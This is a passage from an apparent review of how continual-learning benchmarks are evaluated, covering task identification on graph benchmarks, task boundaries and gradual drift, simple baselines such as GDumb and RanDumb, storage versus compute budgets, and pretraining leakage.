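TPP identifies the task by comparing averages. During training, it blends each node's features with those of its neighbours three times, then stores the average over the task's training nodes, with an adjustment for how many neighbours each node has. This average is the task's prototype. At test time, TPP computes the same kind of average over all the test nodes in the graph it receives, and picks the task with the nearest prototype:

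$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \,\lVert p_{\text{test}} - p_t \rVert.$$

The method then classifies every node with that task's parameters. Those parameters never change after training on the task ends, so there is no forgetting.

Niu and colleagues report that this method identifies the task correctly every time on all four CGLB graphs. It works because all the nodes in a test graph come from the same task. A single paper may be hard to assign to a task, but the average of hundreds or thousands of papers from the same two fields is very distinctive. On Arxiv and Reddit, even averaging the raw features, without using the edges, always identifies the right task.

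The setting is still formally class-incremental because the model receives no task label, but the grouping of the test nodes reveals which task they belong to. TPP therefore chooses between two classes, while joint training chooses among 40 or more. This explains how TPP scores 85.4% on Arxiv in the original experiments, against 51.3% for joint training. A jointly trained model that also receives the task's identity is a fairer reference, and it scores 90.3%.

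Two further experiments by Niu and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on task identification. When they removed it from TPP, accuracy fell to between 2% and 3% on all four graphs. They also added it to TWP at test time, without retraining, and TWP's accuracy on Arxiv rose from 6.7% to 89.4%. TWP had evidently kept nearly all of its ability to distinguish the two classes within each task. Its original score was low because it could not compare classes from different tasks, which is what Farquhar and Gal found for regularization methods on Split MNIST.

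Lim and Lee state the assumption and test what happens without it. CoPE-CGL stores up to ten prototypes per task, one for each of the largest clusters of linked nodes. It matches each test node to the task with the most similar prototype, then assigns the whole graph to the task matched most often. On Arxiv, only 55% of nodes are matched to the right task, but every test graph is assigned correctly.

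The harder test merged the test nodes of consecutive tasks into one graph and restored the edges between them. Methods that identify tasks then had to identify each node's task separately.

| Method | Arxiv: one task per graph | Arxiv: two tasks per graph | Reddit: one task per graph | Reddit: two tasks per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT | 40.3% | 40.1% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| TAAM | 83.3% | 37.5% | 99.6% | 50.7% |
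| SAFER | 93.3% | 28.2% | 99.6% | 59.3% |
| TPP | 94.4% | 10.0% | 99.3% | 72.9% |
| CoPE-CGL | 94.9% | 55.9% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Joint training | 60.5% | 69.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

On Arxiv, TPP falls from 94.4% to 10.0%, and CaT, a replay method with one classifier for all classes, overtakes every method that uses separate parameters except CoPE-CGL. Joint training now beats them all, as one would expect. TPP's drop may overstate its weakness, because Niu and colleagues did not design it to handle nodes separately and Lim and Lee had to adapt it. The restored edges also change the nodes' neighbourhoods. But CoPE-CGL also falls, by 39 points, and Lim and Lee attribute its remaining errors on Arxiv to choosing the wrong task rather than the wrong class within a task.

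The usual test is reasonable if users submit whole batches of papers from the same narrow field, because the model can use that fact in practice too. If papers arrive one at a time or in mixed batches, the 95% scores greatly overstate how well the model would do.

Other attempts to make the benchmarks stricter do not always address this problem. Liu and Zhang point out that training and test nodes usually belong to the same graph, which can leak information about the test nodes during training, so they put the two sets in separate graphs. However, their method, TAAM, identifies one task for each test graph, so it still benefits from the grouping.

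Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter approach in *MAEM*. They keep the edges between tasks and assign each test node to a task individually. Each task has its own classifier and a small network trained to fill in missing parts of that task's node descriptions. A test node goes to the task whose network reconstructs it most accurately. They report better results than earlier methods on four class-incremental graph benchmarks. Because the method does not assume that the other nodes in the test graph belong to the same task, its scores are closer to what the class-incremental scenario is meant to measure.

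## What happens when task boundaries are moved, blurred or removed

In most of the tests described so far, the experimenter decides where one task ends and the next begins. Splitting MNIST into pairs of digits gives natural boundaries, but most real data has none. A company that keeps retraining a spam filter could count each day, month or year of mail as a task. The choice affects the forgetting score, sometimes without changing the model.

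### The stream, the cut and the learner

Korte and colleagues distinguish three parts of a continual learning experiment that papers often conflate. The stream is the data in the order it arrives, the cut is the division of that stream into tasks, and the learner is the model and its training method, including everything the model has learned so far.

Words such as "similar" have different meanings for the stream, the tasks and the network. Two moments in a stream are similar if their data is alike. Two tasks can be similar on average even though each covers varied data, and dividing the same stream differently would make them more or less similar. Two tasks are similar for a particular network if it handles them with the same internal features. A finding that similar tasks cause more forgetting is therefore hard to apply elsewhere unless the paper specifies which kind of similarity it measured.

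Korte and colleagues used an artificial stream to test the effect of the cut. A small network, the teacher, turns ten random numbers into two outputs. Its weights move along a fixed path, so the correct outputs gradually change. A larger network, the student, learns without any protection against forgetting to reproduce the teacher's outputs. They cut the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, keeping the total at 10,000 training examples. After the last task, they measured the student's error on every task along the path.

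With a finer division into tasks, the student did worse on tasks that differed most from the final one and better on tasks that resembled it, even if they came much earlier. Reversing the order of the 50 tasks also reversed the pattern of errors along the path. Shuffling them removed any relation between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it.

However, the experiment changes the data as well as the boundaries. Each task uses the teacher's weights at a single point on the path. Cutting the path into 5 tasks gives the student 2,000 examples from each of 5 points, while cutting it into 50 gives 200 examples from each of 50 points. Some of the difference may come from this.

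### Why the score can change when the model does not

A made-up example isolates the effect of where the data is divided into tasks. Suppose a model trains on four weeks of data, one week after another, using a method that ignores task boundaries. The table gives its accuracy on test data from each week.

| Accuracy (%) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | 90 | – | – | – |
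| After week 2 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| After week 3 | 60 | 70 | 90 | – |
| After week 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

If each week is a task, accuracy on the first three tasks falls by 40, 30 and 20 points, so average forgetting is 30 points. If the experimenter makes two tasks of two weeks each, accuracy on the first task falls from 80% after week 2 (the mean of 70% on week 1 and 90% on week 2) to 55% after week 4, and forgetting is 25 points. If the only boundary comes after week 3, accuracy on the first task falls from 73.3% to 60%, and forgetting is 13.3 points.

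The model makes the same predictions in all three cases. The score changes because it includes only losses that happen after a task ends. By the end of week 3, the model has already lost 30 points on week 1. If those three weeks form one task, its starting score is measured after this loss, so the loss isn't counted.

For many methods, moving a task boundary also changes the training. At each boundary, EWC and LwF record what to protect, and networks with separate heads switch heads. Some replay methods also use the boundaries to decide which examples to store. Korte and colleagues therefore predict that moving the boundaries will leave accuracy on each example unchanged only if the training method doesn't use the boundaries.

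### Moving the boundaries in real data

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested this on 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider. Their model forecasts one property of the traffic at 100 internet addresses, ten minutes ahead. They kept the data and model the same but cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The table shows average squared error multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

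| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

EWC has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. With plain sequential training, forgetting (the rise in error on earlier tasks) is 0.08 for 9-day tasks, 0.11 for 30-day tasks and 5.71 for 44-day tasks. A researcher who tried only the 9-day and 30-day tasks would conclude that this model hardly forgets.

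Filat and colleagues divide the values to be forecast by the largest one in each task's training data, so the cut also slightly changes the scale of the errors. Training on a task stops early if the model stops improving, so the number of updates can vary too. The change of scale can't explain why EWC's rank changes, because all four methods share the same scale within a cut. But with 9-day and 30-day tasks, the gaps between methods are small, so those rankings may not be reliable.

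Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training any model. They measure how much the data differs between neighbouring tasks, and between tasks further apart. Then they move each boundary at random by up to one day and calculate how much these two sets of differences change. If $D_{\text{near}}$ is the change in the first set and $D_{\text{far}}$ the change in the second, the overall change is

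$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{near}}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{far}}^2}.$$

The average of $D$ over many random boundary moves is high if the cut is fragile. This can happen when a boundary lies close to a sudden change or a short burst of traffic, because a small move then puts the event in a different task. The average was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The 44-day cut looked most robust by this measure but produced by far the largest errors. The check can warn that a boundary is arbitrary, but it doesn't predict how well models will do.

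How data is grouped into tasks can matter as much as how long the tasks are. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (Jhajj and Lin, 2025) uses a knowledge graph, FB15k-237, which stores facts as links between things, such as "Paris – capital of – France". It has 272,115 training facts and 237 types of link, called relations. The model learns a list of numbers for each thing and each relation, so that adding the numbers for "capital of" to those for "Paris" gives roughly those for "France". Jhajj and Lin test the model by hiding one end of a fact and checking how high the model ranks the right answer. The score is the average of 1 divided by that rank.

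The facts were divided into four tasks in two ways. In one version, each task had its own set of about 59 relations. In the other, the facts were assigned to tasks at random, so most relations appeared in several tasks.

| Division into tasks | Forgetting, plain training | Forgetting, EWC |
|---|---|---|
| By relation | 12.62% | 6.85% |
| At random | 2.81% | 5.08% |

Forgetting under plain training was 9.8 points higher when the tasks had separate relations. This fits the explanation that forgetting is worse when later tasks don't train the model on earlier material. The ranking of the methods also changed. EWC nearly halved forgetting in one version and nearly doubled it in the other.

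Jhajj and Lin take the small gap between EWC's two results as a sign that good methods can handle different ways of dividing data into tasks. But the gap is small partly because EWC made forgetting worse on the random tasks. The experiment also changes the order in which facts arrive, so by Korte and colleagues' definitions it compares two data streams as well as two task divisions.

### Blurring the boundaries

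Real data often changes gradually, as when interest in one research topic grows for years while interest in an older one fades. The DRIFT benchmark, by Sun and colleagues, imitates this by letting tasks overlap in time. It uses three of the graphs from CGLB (CoraFull, Arxiv and Reddit) and adds RomanEmpire, a graph of the words in a long Wikipedia article, which the model sorts into 18 grammatical roles. Each task still has two classes, but the model receives no task labels or boundaries.

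The stream consists of small batches, usually of ten nodes, and the learner trains on each batch once. DRIFT gives every task a centre on the time axis, $\mu_k$, which is the midpoint of the period the task would occupy if the tasks came strictly one after another. For each batch $t$, it calculates a value $g_k(t)$ for task $k$ and divides it by the total for all $K$ tasks. The result, $\alpha_k(t)$, is the share of the batch that comes from task $k$:

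$$g_k(t) = e^{-(t-\mu_k)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \alpha_k(t) = \frac{g_k(t)}{g_1(t)+\dots+g_K(t)}.$$

The value $g_k(t)$ follows a Gaussian curve that peaks at the task's centre. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. The width of the curves, set by $\sigma$, determines how much the tasks overlap.

Suppose there are three tasks of 100 batches each, with centres at batches 50, 150 and 250. If $\sigma$ is 20, batch 50 comes almost entirely from task 1, and batch 100 comes half from task 1 and half from task 2. If $\sigma$ is 100, batch 50 is 57% task 1, 35% task 2 and 8% task 3, so a batch of ten nodes would contain six, three and one from these tasks. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the switches between tasks become abrupt again.

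Sun and colleagues score each method by its average accuracy over the whole stream, because the overlapping tasks have no clear end. They report that the best method reached 34.9% on the Arxiv dataset, against 71.6% for joint training. The equivalent scores were 34.1% against 86.3% on CoraFull, and 39.9% against 98.0% on Reddit. Part of these gaps comes from testing on classes that have barely begun to appear, rather than from forgetting.

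The paper gives conflicting figures for its version of MAS. In the text, MAS falls from 55.5% on Arxiv with hard switches to 23.1% with Gaussian mixing. But the tables give 38.4% with Gaussian mixing, which would make MAS the best method on that graph, ahead of the one that scored 34.9%. The hard-switch and Gaussian scores also measure different things, since the first is accuracy at the end of the stream and the second is an average over the whole stream.

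Other DRIFT experiments can be compared more fairly because they all report final accuracy. In one, tasks mix only within five batches of each boundary. In two others, a fixed share of every task's data is spread over the whole stream. The table shows final accuracy on Arxiv.

| Type of stream | Plain training | Best method | Lead over plain training | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switches | 12.2% | 55.5% | 43.3 points | 55.5% |
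| Mixing near boundaries | 24.8% | 46.5% | 21.7 points | 41.7% |
| 10% of each task spread out | 11.5% | 23.8% | 12.3 points | 14.1% |
| 30% of each task spread out | 22.6% | 28.1% | 5.5 points | 22.5% |

MAS falls from first place to the level of plain training. This version of MAS isn't given the task boundaries, so it uses changes in its loss to decide when to recalculate which weights to protect. After a hard switch, the loss jumps because the classes are new to the model. Mixing the tasks near a boundary makes the jump smaller but still detectable. If examples of every class appear throughout the stream, there may be no clear jump, and MAS updates its list of important weights at the wrong times or not at all.

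Sun and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they repeated the Gaussian tests with a graph attention network. MAS had exactly the same accuracy and forgetting as plain training on both Arxiv and CoraFull, which suggests that the detector never triggered. But MAS can still work when the change is smooth. With a graph isomorphism network, it scored 39.7% on Arxiv, the highest of any method tested with that network.

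In the table, the best method's lead also shrinks from 43 points to less than 6, although joint training shows that much higher accuracy is possible. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the success of existing methods depends on sharp task boundaries. For example, two of the graph replay methods they tested choose which parts of the graph to store in a way that assumes separate tasks. With 30% of the data spread out, they scored 20.2% and 21.5% on CoraFull, while simple experience replay scored 49.0%.

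### More overlap and returning classes

Overlap between tasks can raise a model's accuracy during the stream but also make it forget more by the end. Sun and colleagues tested three values of $\sigma$ on CoraFull. The share of the stream in which no task dominated the batch was 4% with $\sigma = 3$ and 92% with $\sigma = 20$. The table gives average accuracy over the stream, and forgetting as the average drop from each task's peak accuracy to its final accuracy.

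| Method | Accuracy, σ = 3 | Accuracy, σ = 20 | Forgetting, σ = 3 | Forgetting, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10.6% | 21.9% | 57.1 points | 60.5 points |
| Experience replay | 23.8% | 27.8% | 37.6 points | 48.0 points |
| A-GEM (a cheaper form of GEM) | 21.1% | 29.9% | 38.4 points | 53.9 points |
| DMSG (stores varied nodes and generates more) | 30.3% | 34.1% | 29.6 points | 37.6 points |
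| MAS | 14.0% | 29.8% | 55.0 points | 44.8 points |

Sun and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to mixed batches, which let the model practice several tasks at once. They suggest that forgetting gets worse for most methods because mixing also weakens each task's training signal at any one time, which makes its classes harder to retain.

On RomanEmpire, overlap had the opposite effect on forgetting. As $\sigma$ rose from 20 to 120, forgetting under plain training fell from 36.3 to 8.0 points and average accuracy rose from 36.7% to 49.1%. At $\sigma = 120$, experience replay scored 48.6% and A-GEM 49.2%, so neither method of reducing forgetting did much better than plain training. The effect of overlap therefore depends on the data, and testing on a single graph could support either conclusion.

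$\sigma$ is measured in batches, so its effect depends on how many batches each task fills. A value of 20 produces heavy overlap on CoraFull but light overlap on RomanEmpire, where only 11% of the stream has no dominant task. When Sun and colleagues doubled the batch size on Arxiv, every method improved, by between 1.2 and 6.7 points. They attribute this to larger batches matching the intended mixture more closely. But doubling the batch size also halved the number of batches per task while $\sigma$ stayed at 60, so the tasks overlapped about twice as much.

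Spreading part of each task over the whole stream makes classes recur, which is another realistic feature. The table shows the final accuracy of plain training.

| Type of stream | Arxiv | CoraFull | Reddit | RomanEmpire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switches | 12.2% | 14.1% | 28.3% | 49.4% |
| 10% of each task spread out | 11.5% | 7.2% | 52.8% | 18.2% |
| 30% of each task spread out | 22.6% | 14.4% | 79.1% | 31.8% |

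On Reddit, repetition removes most of the problem. At a 30% share, all methods scored between 74.0% and 81.4%, and several did worse than plain training. On the other graphs, raising the share from 10% to 30% helps, but the results are not consistently better than with hard switches, and on RomanEmpire they are much worse. A network that trains on each batch only once may get too little repetition to benefit as the linear models of Evron and colleagues did.

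### Photographs in the order people uploaded them

Another approach keeps data in the order it originally appeared. *The CLEAR Benchmark* uses photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. It has ten classes whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and an eleventh for everything else. The stream has ten periods, each with 300 labelled images per class, plus an earlier set of unlabelled images for pretraining. CLIP, an image-and-text model, retrieved likely examples, and crowd workers removed the mistakes.

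CLEAR is a domain-incremental test because every class appears in every period. Training on new data therefore also gives a network practice on old classes. The results show little forgetting. A network with experience replay averaged 77.3% accuracy on the period it had just trained on and 79.3% on earlier ones. For EWC, the averages were 76.6% and 76.5%.

Accuracy was lower on future periods than on past ones. The replay network scored 75.6% on the next period and averaged 72.4% across all later ones. A simpler classifier built on pretrained features and trained only on the first period scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth. *The CLEAR Benchmark* therefore recommends testing each model on the next period, since a company that releases a model will use it on future images. But each period's images become training data after the test, which leaves no separate images for measuring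 forgetting.

GDumb discards the network after each task and trains a new one on stored examples. It does quite well on tests with abrupt changes, where earlier training helps little with new tasks, but on CLEAR it scored 66.0% on the current period, 11 points below experience replay. Continuing to train the old network helps more when the data changes gradually.

CLEAR still has boundaries, because the experimenters divide the stream into equal periods and tell the learner when each one ends. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses it this way, taking a version with 100 classes and making each of ten years a task.

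*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) removed task boundaries. Its benchmark, CLOC, contains 39 million photographs in time order, and the model must predict which of 712 regions each one comes from. The benchmark measures online accuracy and separately tests retention on images from the whole stream. In the experiments, no single learning rate was best for both adapting quickly and retaining old knowledge.

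Online accuracy has the same weakness on CLOC as on the stream of landmark photographs. The blind classifier that Hammoud and colleagues tested was right 17% of the time by repeating the most common of the last ten locations, compared with 2% for their random baseline. They then compared two ways of choosing training examples:

| Training data | Accuracy on the next images | Accuracy on images from the whole stream |
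|---|---|---|
| The most recent images | 24% | 1% |
| A random sample of all past images | 14% | 18% |

The network that trained on recent images scores better on the first test but retains almost nothing. Hammoud and colleagues had to delay the near-future accuracy test on CLOC by 16,384 images before repeating recent locations as predictions stopped helping.

According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), the original CLOC study removed some of these short-term patterns before scoring, but later papers generally left them in. The 2024 paper nearly doubled the best earlier average accuracy on CLOC without removing them, so some of the gain may come from runs of photographs taken in the same place rather than from better recognition of locations.

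### What is still artificial

Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks, including CLEAR and CLOC. None varied how abruptly the data changes while holding fixed how the learner receives it, for example in blocks it can revisit or in a single pass. So if a method does better on CLEAR than on Split CIFAR-100, a researcher can't tell which difference was responsible. DRIFT, which is not in their review, comes closer because it varies the overlap between tasks while the learner always makes a single pass. But it creates gradual change by applying a formula to graphs that were not collected as streams.

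All these streams are also fixed before the learner starts. DRIFT generates each one once and stores it, so every method receives the same batches. This makes comparisons fair, but the learner's answers have no effect on what it receives next. A model that predicts a photograph of Paris was taken in Tokyo still receives the right label, followed by the next photograph in the archive.

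## What simple baselines, storage and computing budgets reveal

A method can score well on these benchmarks without learning much from the stream. One way to check is to run a much simpler method that clearly lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If the simple method scores as well, a high score is poor evidence of that ability.

### Training only on stored images

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) designed such a method, *GDumb*, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". It keeps a balanced sample of the stream in a memory with room for $k$ images. When an image arrives, GDumb stores it if its class is new or has fewer stored images than $k$ divided by the number of classes seen so far. If the memory is full, GDumb first deletes a random image from the largest class.

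Suppose the memory holds six images, three of cats and three of dogs, and images of horses begin to arrive. The first horse replaces a cat or a dog, chosen at random. The second replaces an image from whichever class still has three. The memory now holds two images of each class, so GDumb discards every later horse.

GDumb only stores images while the stream is running. At test time, it trains a new network from scratch on those images alone, so the discarded images have no influence on the network. For task-incremental tests, GDumb ignores the outputs that belong to other tasks.

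For each test, the table compares GDumb with the best other result that Prabhu and colleagues list. The class-incremental CIFAR-100 rows give accuracy averaged over the run, and the other rows give final accuracy.

| Test | Images stored | GDumb | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, class-incremental, one pass | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 200 | 35.0% | 29.8% |
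| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then one at a time | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4% | 61.4% |

GDumb does best when the other methods may use each image from the stream only once. It loses badly on the 20-task version of Split CIFAR-100, where the other methods can make many passes over each task. iCaRL beats it there by 14 points, but loses to it by 14 points when the classes arrive one at a time after the first 50. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods that correct a network's bias towards recent classes may have an advantage on fewer tasks with more classes each, but deteriorate quickly over a long series of small tasks.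 With 2,000 stored images, GDumb finished the 20-task test with only 24.1% accuracy on all 100 classes.

Where GDumb wins, the other methods learned less from the whole stream than a new network learns from a small sample. On Split CIFAR-10, a sample of 500 images is 1% of the training data. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method accumulates knowledge. GDumb itself doesn't accumulate knowledge, and Prabhu and colleagues do not claim that it solves continual learning. It has no working model between tests and must train a new one each time someone wants an up-to-date answer.

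GDumb also benefits because a one-pass test limits how often a method may train on images from the stream, but not on images in its memory. In a supplement, Prabhu and colleagues varied the number of passes over 500 stored CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 28.4% after 8 passes, 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. Training once at the end is still quick, and took 60 seconds in one test, compared with 250 seconds for EWC and 5,238 for GEM on a faster processor. Retraining after every task would multiply that time by the number of tasks.

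### Replacing learned features with random ones

An image classifier has layers that turn pixels into features, and a final layer that uses those features to choose a class. To test whether continual training produces good features, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned features with random ones in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*. Their method, RanDumb, stores no images and processes each one once.

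RanDumb first draws $D$ random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ and never changes them. It turns the pixels $x$ of each image into the features

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1^\top x), \sin(\omega_1^\top x), \dots, \cos(\omega_D^\top x), \sin(\omega_D^\top x)\right].$$

It then keeps a running average $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$, and a matrix $S$ that records how the features vary together. A test image goes to the class with the nearest average, after an adjustment for that variation:

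$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

RanDumb builds its classifier from averages, which don't depend on the order of the data. It therefore ends up with the same classifier whether the classes arrive one at a time or mixed together, and learning new classes doesn't overwrite what it learned about old ones. Accuracy on old classes can still fall as new ones arrive, but only because there are more classes to choose from.

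The table gives final accuracy when each task contains a single class. PEC was the best earlier method in this setting, and miniImageNet has 100 classes of photographs.

| Method | Images stored | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 500 | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 8.2% | – |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
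| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Joint training, one pass | All | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

RanDumb comes first among the continual learning methods on three of the four datasets. Its lead shrinks or disappears when other methods can store more images. With 1,000 stored images, for example, GDumb reaches 61.2% on CIFAR-10.

These results are good evidence that, with one pass and little storage, the tested methods learn worse features than a random formula provides. They don't prove that learning features is useless, because a single pass limits even joint training. Joint training reaches only 33.0% on CIFAR-100, so RanDumb comes close to an upper bound that is itself low. Prabhu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to tests of this kind and suggest that such tests may be too constrained for good features to develop. RanDumb's features are fixed, so a longer stream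 would not improve them.

### What storage and training cost

Most of the tests described so far limit how many old images a method may keep, but not how much computing it may use. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) write in *Forget Forgetting* that many class-incremental benchmarks let a method keep 20 images per class, or about 4% of the training data. They argue that this limits storage even though storage is cheaper than computing.

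A made-up example shows the difference in cost. Suppose a service receives 100,000 photographs a month, totaling 10 gigabytes. Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the prices that Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) use in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*. Assume that the processor can train on a million images an hour, counting each repeat, and that a network needs 30 passes over its data.

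| Policy | Storing old images for a year | Training for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, retrain on all of it every month | $15.60 | $702 |
| Keep everything, train on 3 million images a month, counting repeats | $15.60 | $108 |
| Keep 4%, train on 3 million images a month, counting repeats | $0.62 | $108 |

Deleting 96% of the old images saves about $15, while capping training saves $594. The gap is larger in real benchmarks. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that storing the CLEAR dataset costs a few cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. For a standard ImageNet benchmark with 1,000 classes, the figures are 66 cents and $500.

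### Limiting computing instead of storage

Prabhu and colleagues therefore reversed the usual rules, letting every method keep all past images but fixing the number of training steps. In one test, a network already trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes learned 1,000 more over 20 periods, with 400 training steps per period and 1,500 images per step. By the last period, this was enough to cover only a quarter of the stored images.

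Methods that need extra computation got fewer training steps. Distillation methods such as LwF, which must also run a saved copy of the network, got 267 instead of 400. Methods that run the network on many stored images to choose the most useful ones got 200.

No method consistently beat simple replay, which draws old and new images at random, with equal numbers from each class. Simple replay averaged 55.9% when the new images arrived in random order and 64.9% when they arrived class by class, while the best distillation methods averaged 54.9% and 64.0%. On a stream of landmark photographs in time order, simple replay led by much more, with 35.7% against 26.4%.

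The one-point gaps may partly come from how the training steps were allotted. Prabhu and colleagues assume that computing an answer takes half as much computing as the gradient, or a third of a full training step. By that figure, distillation should have had 300 steps, not 267. This difference is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap on landmarks. The size of the budget clearly matters, though, since simple replay led on landmarks by 11.4 points with 40 steps per period and by 3.9 with 400. A ranking from a test with unlimited computing may therefore not hold for a system that has to keep up with incoming data.

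*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) found that existing methods improved little when they could keep every image instead of 40,000, because they had no time to train on the extra ones. The paper's alternative, Adaptive Continual Memory (ACM), hardly trains. It passes each image through a fixed, pretrained network, stores the resulting 256 numbers with the correct label, and classifies a new image by a vote among the most similar stored entries.

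On held-out images from the whole stream, ACM scored about 20 points higher than methods that kept training their networks, on both landmarks and CLOC. Its lead in online accuracy was 35 points on landmarks and 5 on CLOC, but these figures are less reliable. ACM stores each labelled image before predicting the next, so runs of photographs from the same place can raise its online accuracy, as they did for the blind classifier of Hammoud and colleagues, but not its held-out accuracy.

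ACM searches 40 million stored items in a few milliseconds. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that a year of continuous video would add about 900 gigabytes, which would cost about $20 a year to store. At the cloud price in the example above, storing this data would cost about $18 a month by the end of the first year, which is still little compared with the cost of training.

Cho and colleagues tested replay on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and found that storing more images reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on new tasks. When all the data from ten equal tasks is stored, the tenth task supplies only a tenth of the training data. Cho and colleagues also argue that old and new data then change the weights in similar ways, so the network reuses its old features instead of learning new ones. Resetting the weights before each task restored the network's ability to learn, but it loses the computation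 saved by continuing to train the same network. Their method resets only the less important weights and averages the weights during training. It matched or beat more complex methods with a third to a quarter of the computation.

### Privacy rules and small devices

Researchers usually defend storage limits as a stand-in for restrictions other than the price of storage. *FETCH* (2024) notes that licences and privacy concerns can prevent a system from keeping raw images, and *CI-CBM* (2026) points out that stored examples may expose confidential information. A robot or phone may also have little room for data.

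Prabhu and colleagues reply that a limit of 2,000 images does not represent a privacy rule, because the method still keeps some private images and chooses which ones to delete. A law or contract would normally determine which images to delete. Deleting them may not be enough, since researchers have reconstructed training images from a network's weights. Protecting privacy may therefore require the network to forget, which is the opposite of what the benchmark rewards. A test that allows no stored images fits a strict privacy rule better, but it still doesn't check what can be recovered from the weights.

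The argument from small devices is stronger, but it implies limits on both total memory and computing. In one of the GDumb comparisons, GDumb scored 61.3% using 3.07 megabytes to store 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. LwF scored 19.2% and stored no images, but it needed 4.38 megabytes of extra memory. If only stored images were counted, LwF would appear to use less memory than GDumb.

### What pretrained models do to the tests

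Many recent methods freeze a network pretrained on a large image collection and train only a small classifier on its features. *CIFNet* (2025) explains that the features of old classes then cannot drift, because the weights that produce them never change. This removes a major cause of forgetting, but the network also learns no new features, so the approach works only if the existing features suit the new classes.

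The RanDumb experiments by Prabhu and colleagues show how much the score depends on pretraining. With random features, the classifier reached 28.6% on CIFAR-100. The same kind of classifier reached 86.8% with frozen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In both cases, almost every class arrived separately. The features were fixed in both versions, so neither could forget by changing them, and the 58-point difference comes from pretraining.

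Continuing to train the pretrained network often did not help. SLCA, which does so, also scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100, and on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, it scored 18.2%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen features. But joint training reached 86.9% on Stanford Cars, so better features were possible. Most prompt-tuning methods, which train a small set of extra inputs for a frozen network, collapsed when each task had only one class.

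Scores on the older benchmarks are now high. On Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports 91.5% and 95.1% on its two accuracy measures, using features from a frozen DINOv2 model. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other versions of ImageNet classes, the figures are 83.6% and 88.0%. The best method in the 2020 GDumb comparison scored 46.9% at the end of the 20-task CIFAR-100 test. Better pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement since then.

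The "new" classes also may not be new to these models. *CI-CBM* raises this doubt about models pretrained on ImageNet, and *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025) says that researchers often train from scratch for this reason. The 2026 paper on vision-language calibration replaced CLIP with DINOv2 to rule out that its results came from data CLIP had already seen. However, DINOv2 also learned from a very large image collection, so good results with it do not show that the classes were new.

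Scores can rise considerably when the pretraining data contains copies of the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) tested a pretrained model on ImageNet without further training. Accuracy was 14.1 points higher on images with near-identical copies in the pretraining data than on images without them. Some of this gap may be because widely copied images are easier to recognize, and the experiment did not involve continual learning. But if a model has already seen a class, a continual learning test partly measures whether it can attach a label to something familiar. Korte and colleagues note that when a developer doesn't disclose the pretraining data, researchers can describe only the later training, not everything the model has learned from.

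### Tuning on the whole sequence

Most methods have settings that must be chosen, such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty. Experimenters usually run the whole sequence of tasks with many settings, keep the best, and report its result on the same sequence. Van de Ven and Tolias object that this uses data from every task, although the learner is supposed to see the tasks once and in order. A search of this kind found the much stronger penalty that EWC needed on Split MNIST, but a deployed learner could not run such a search.

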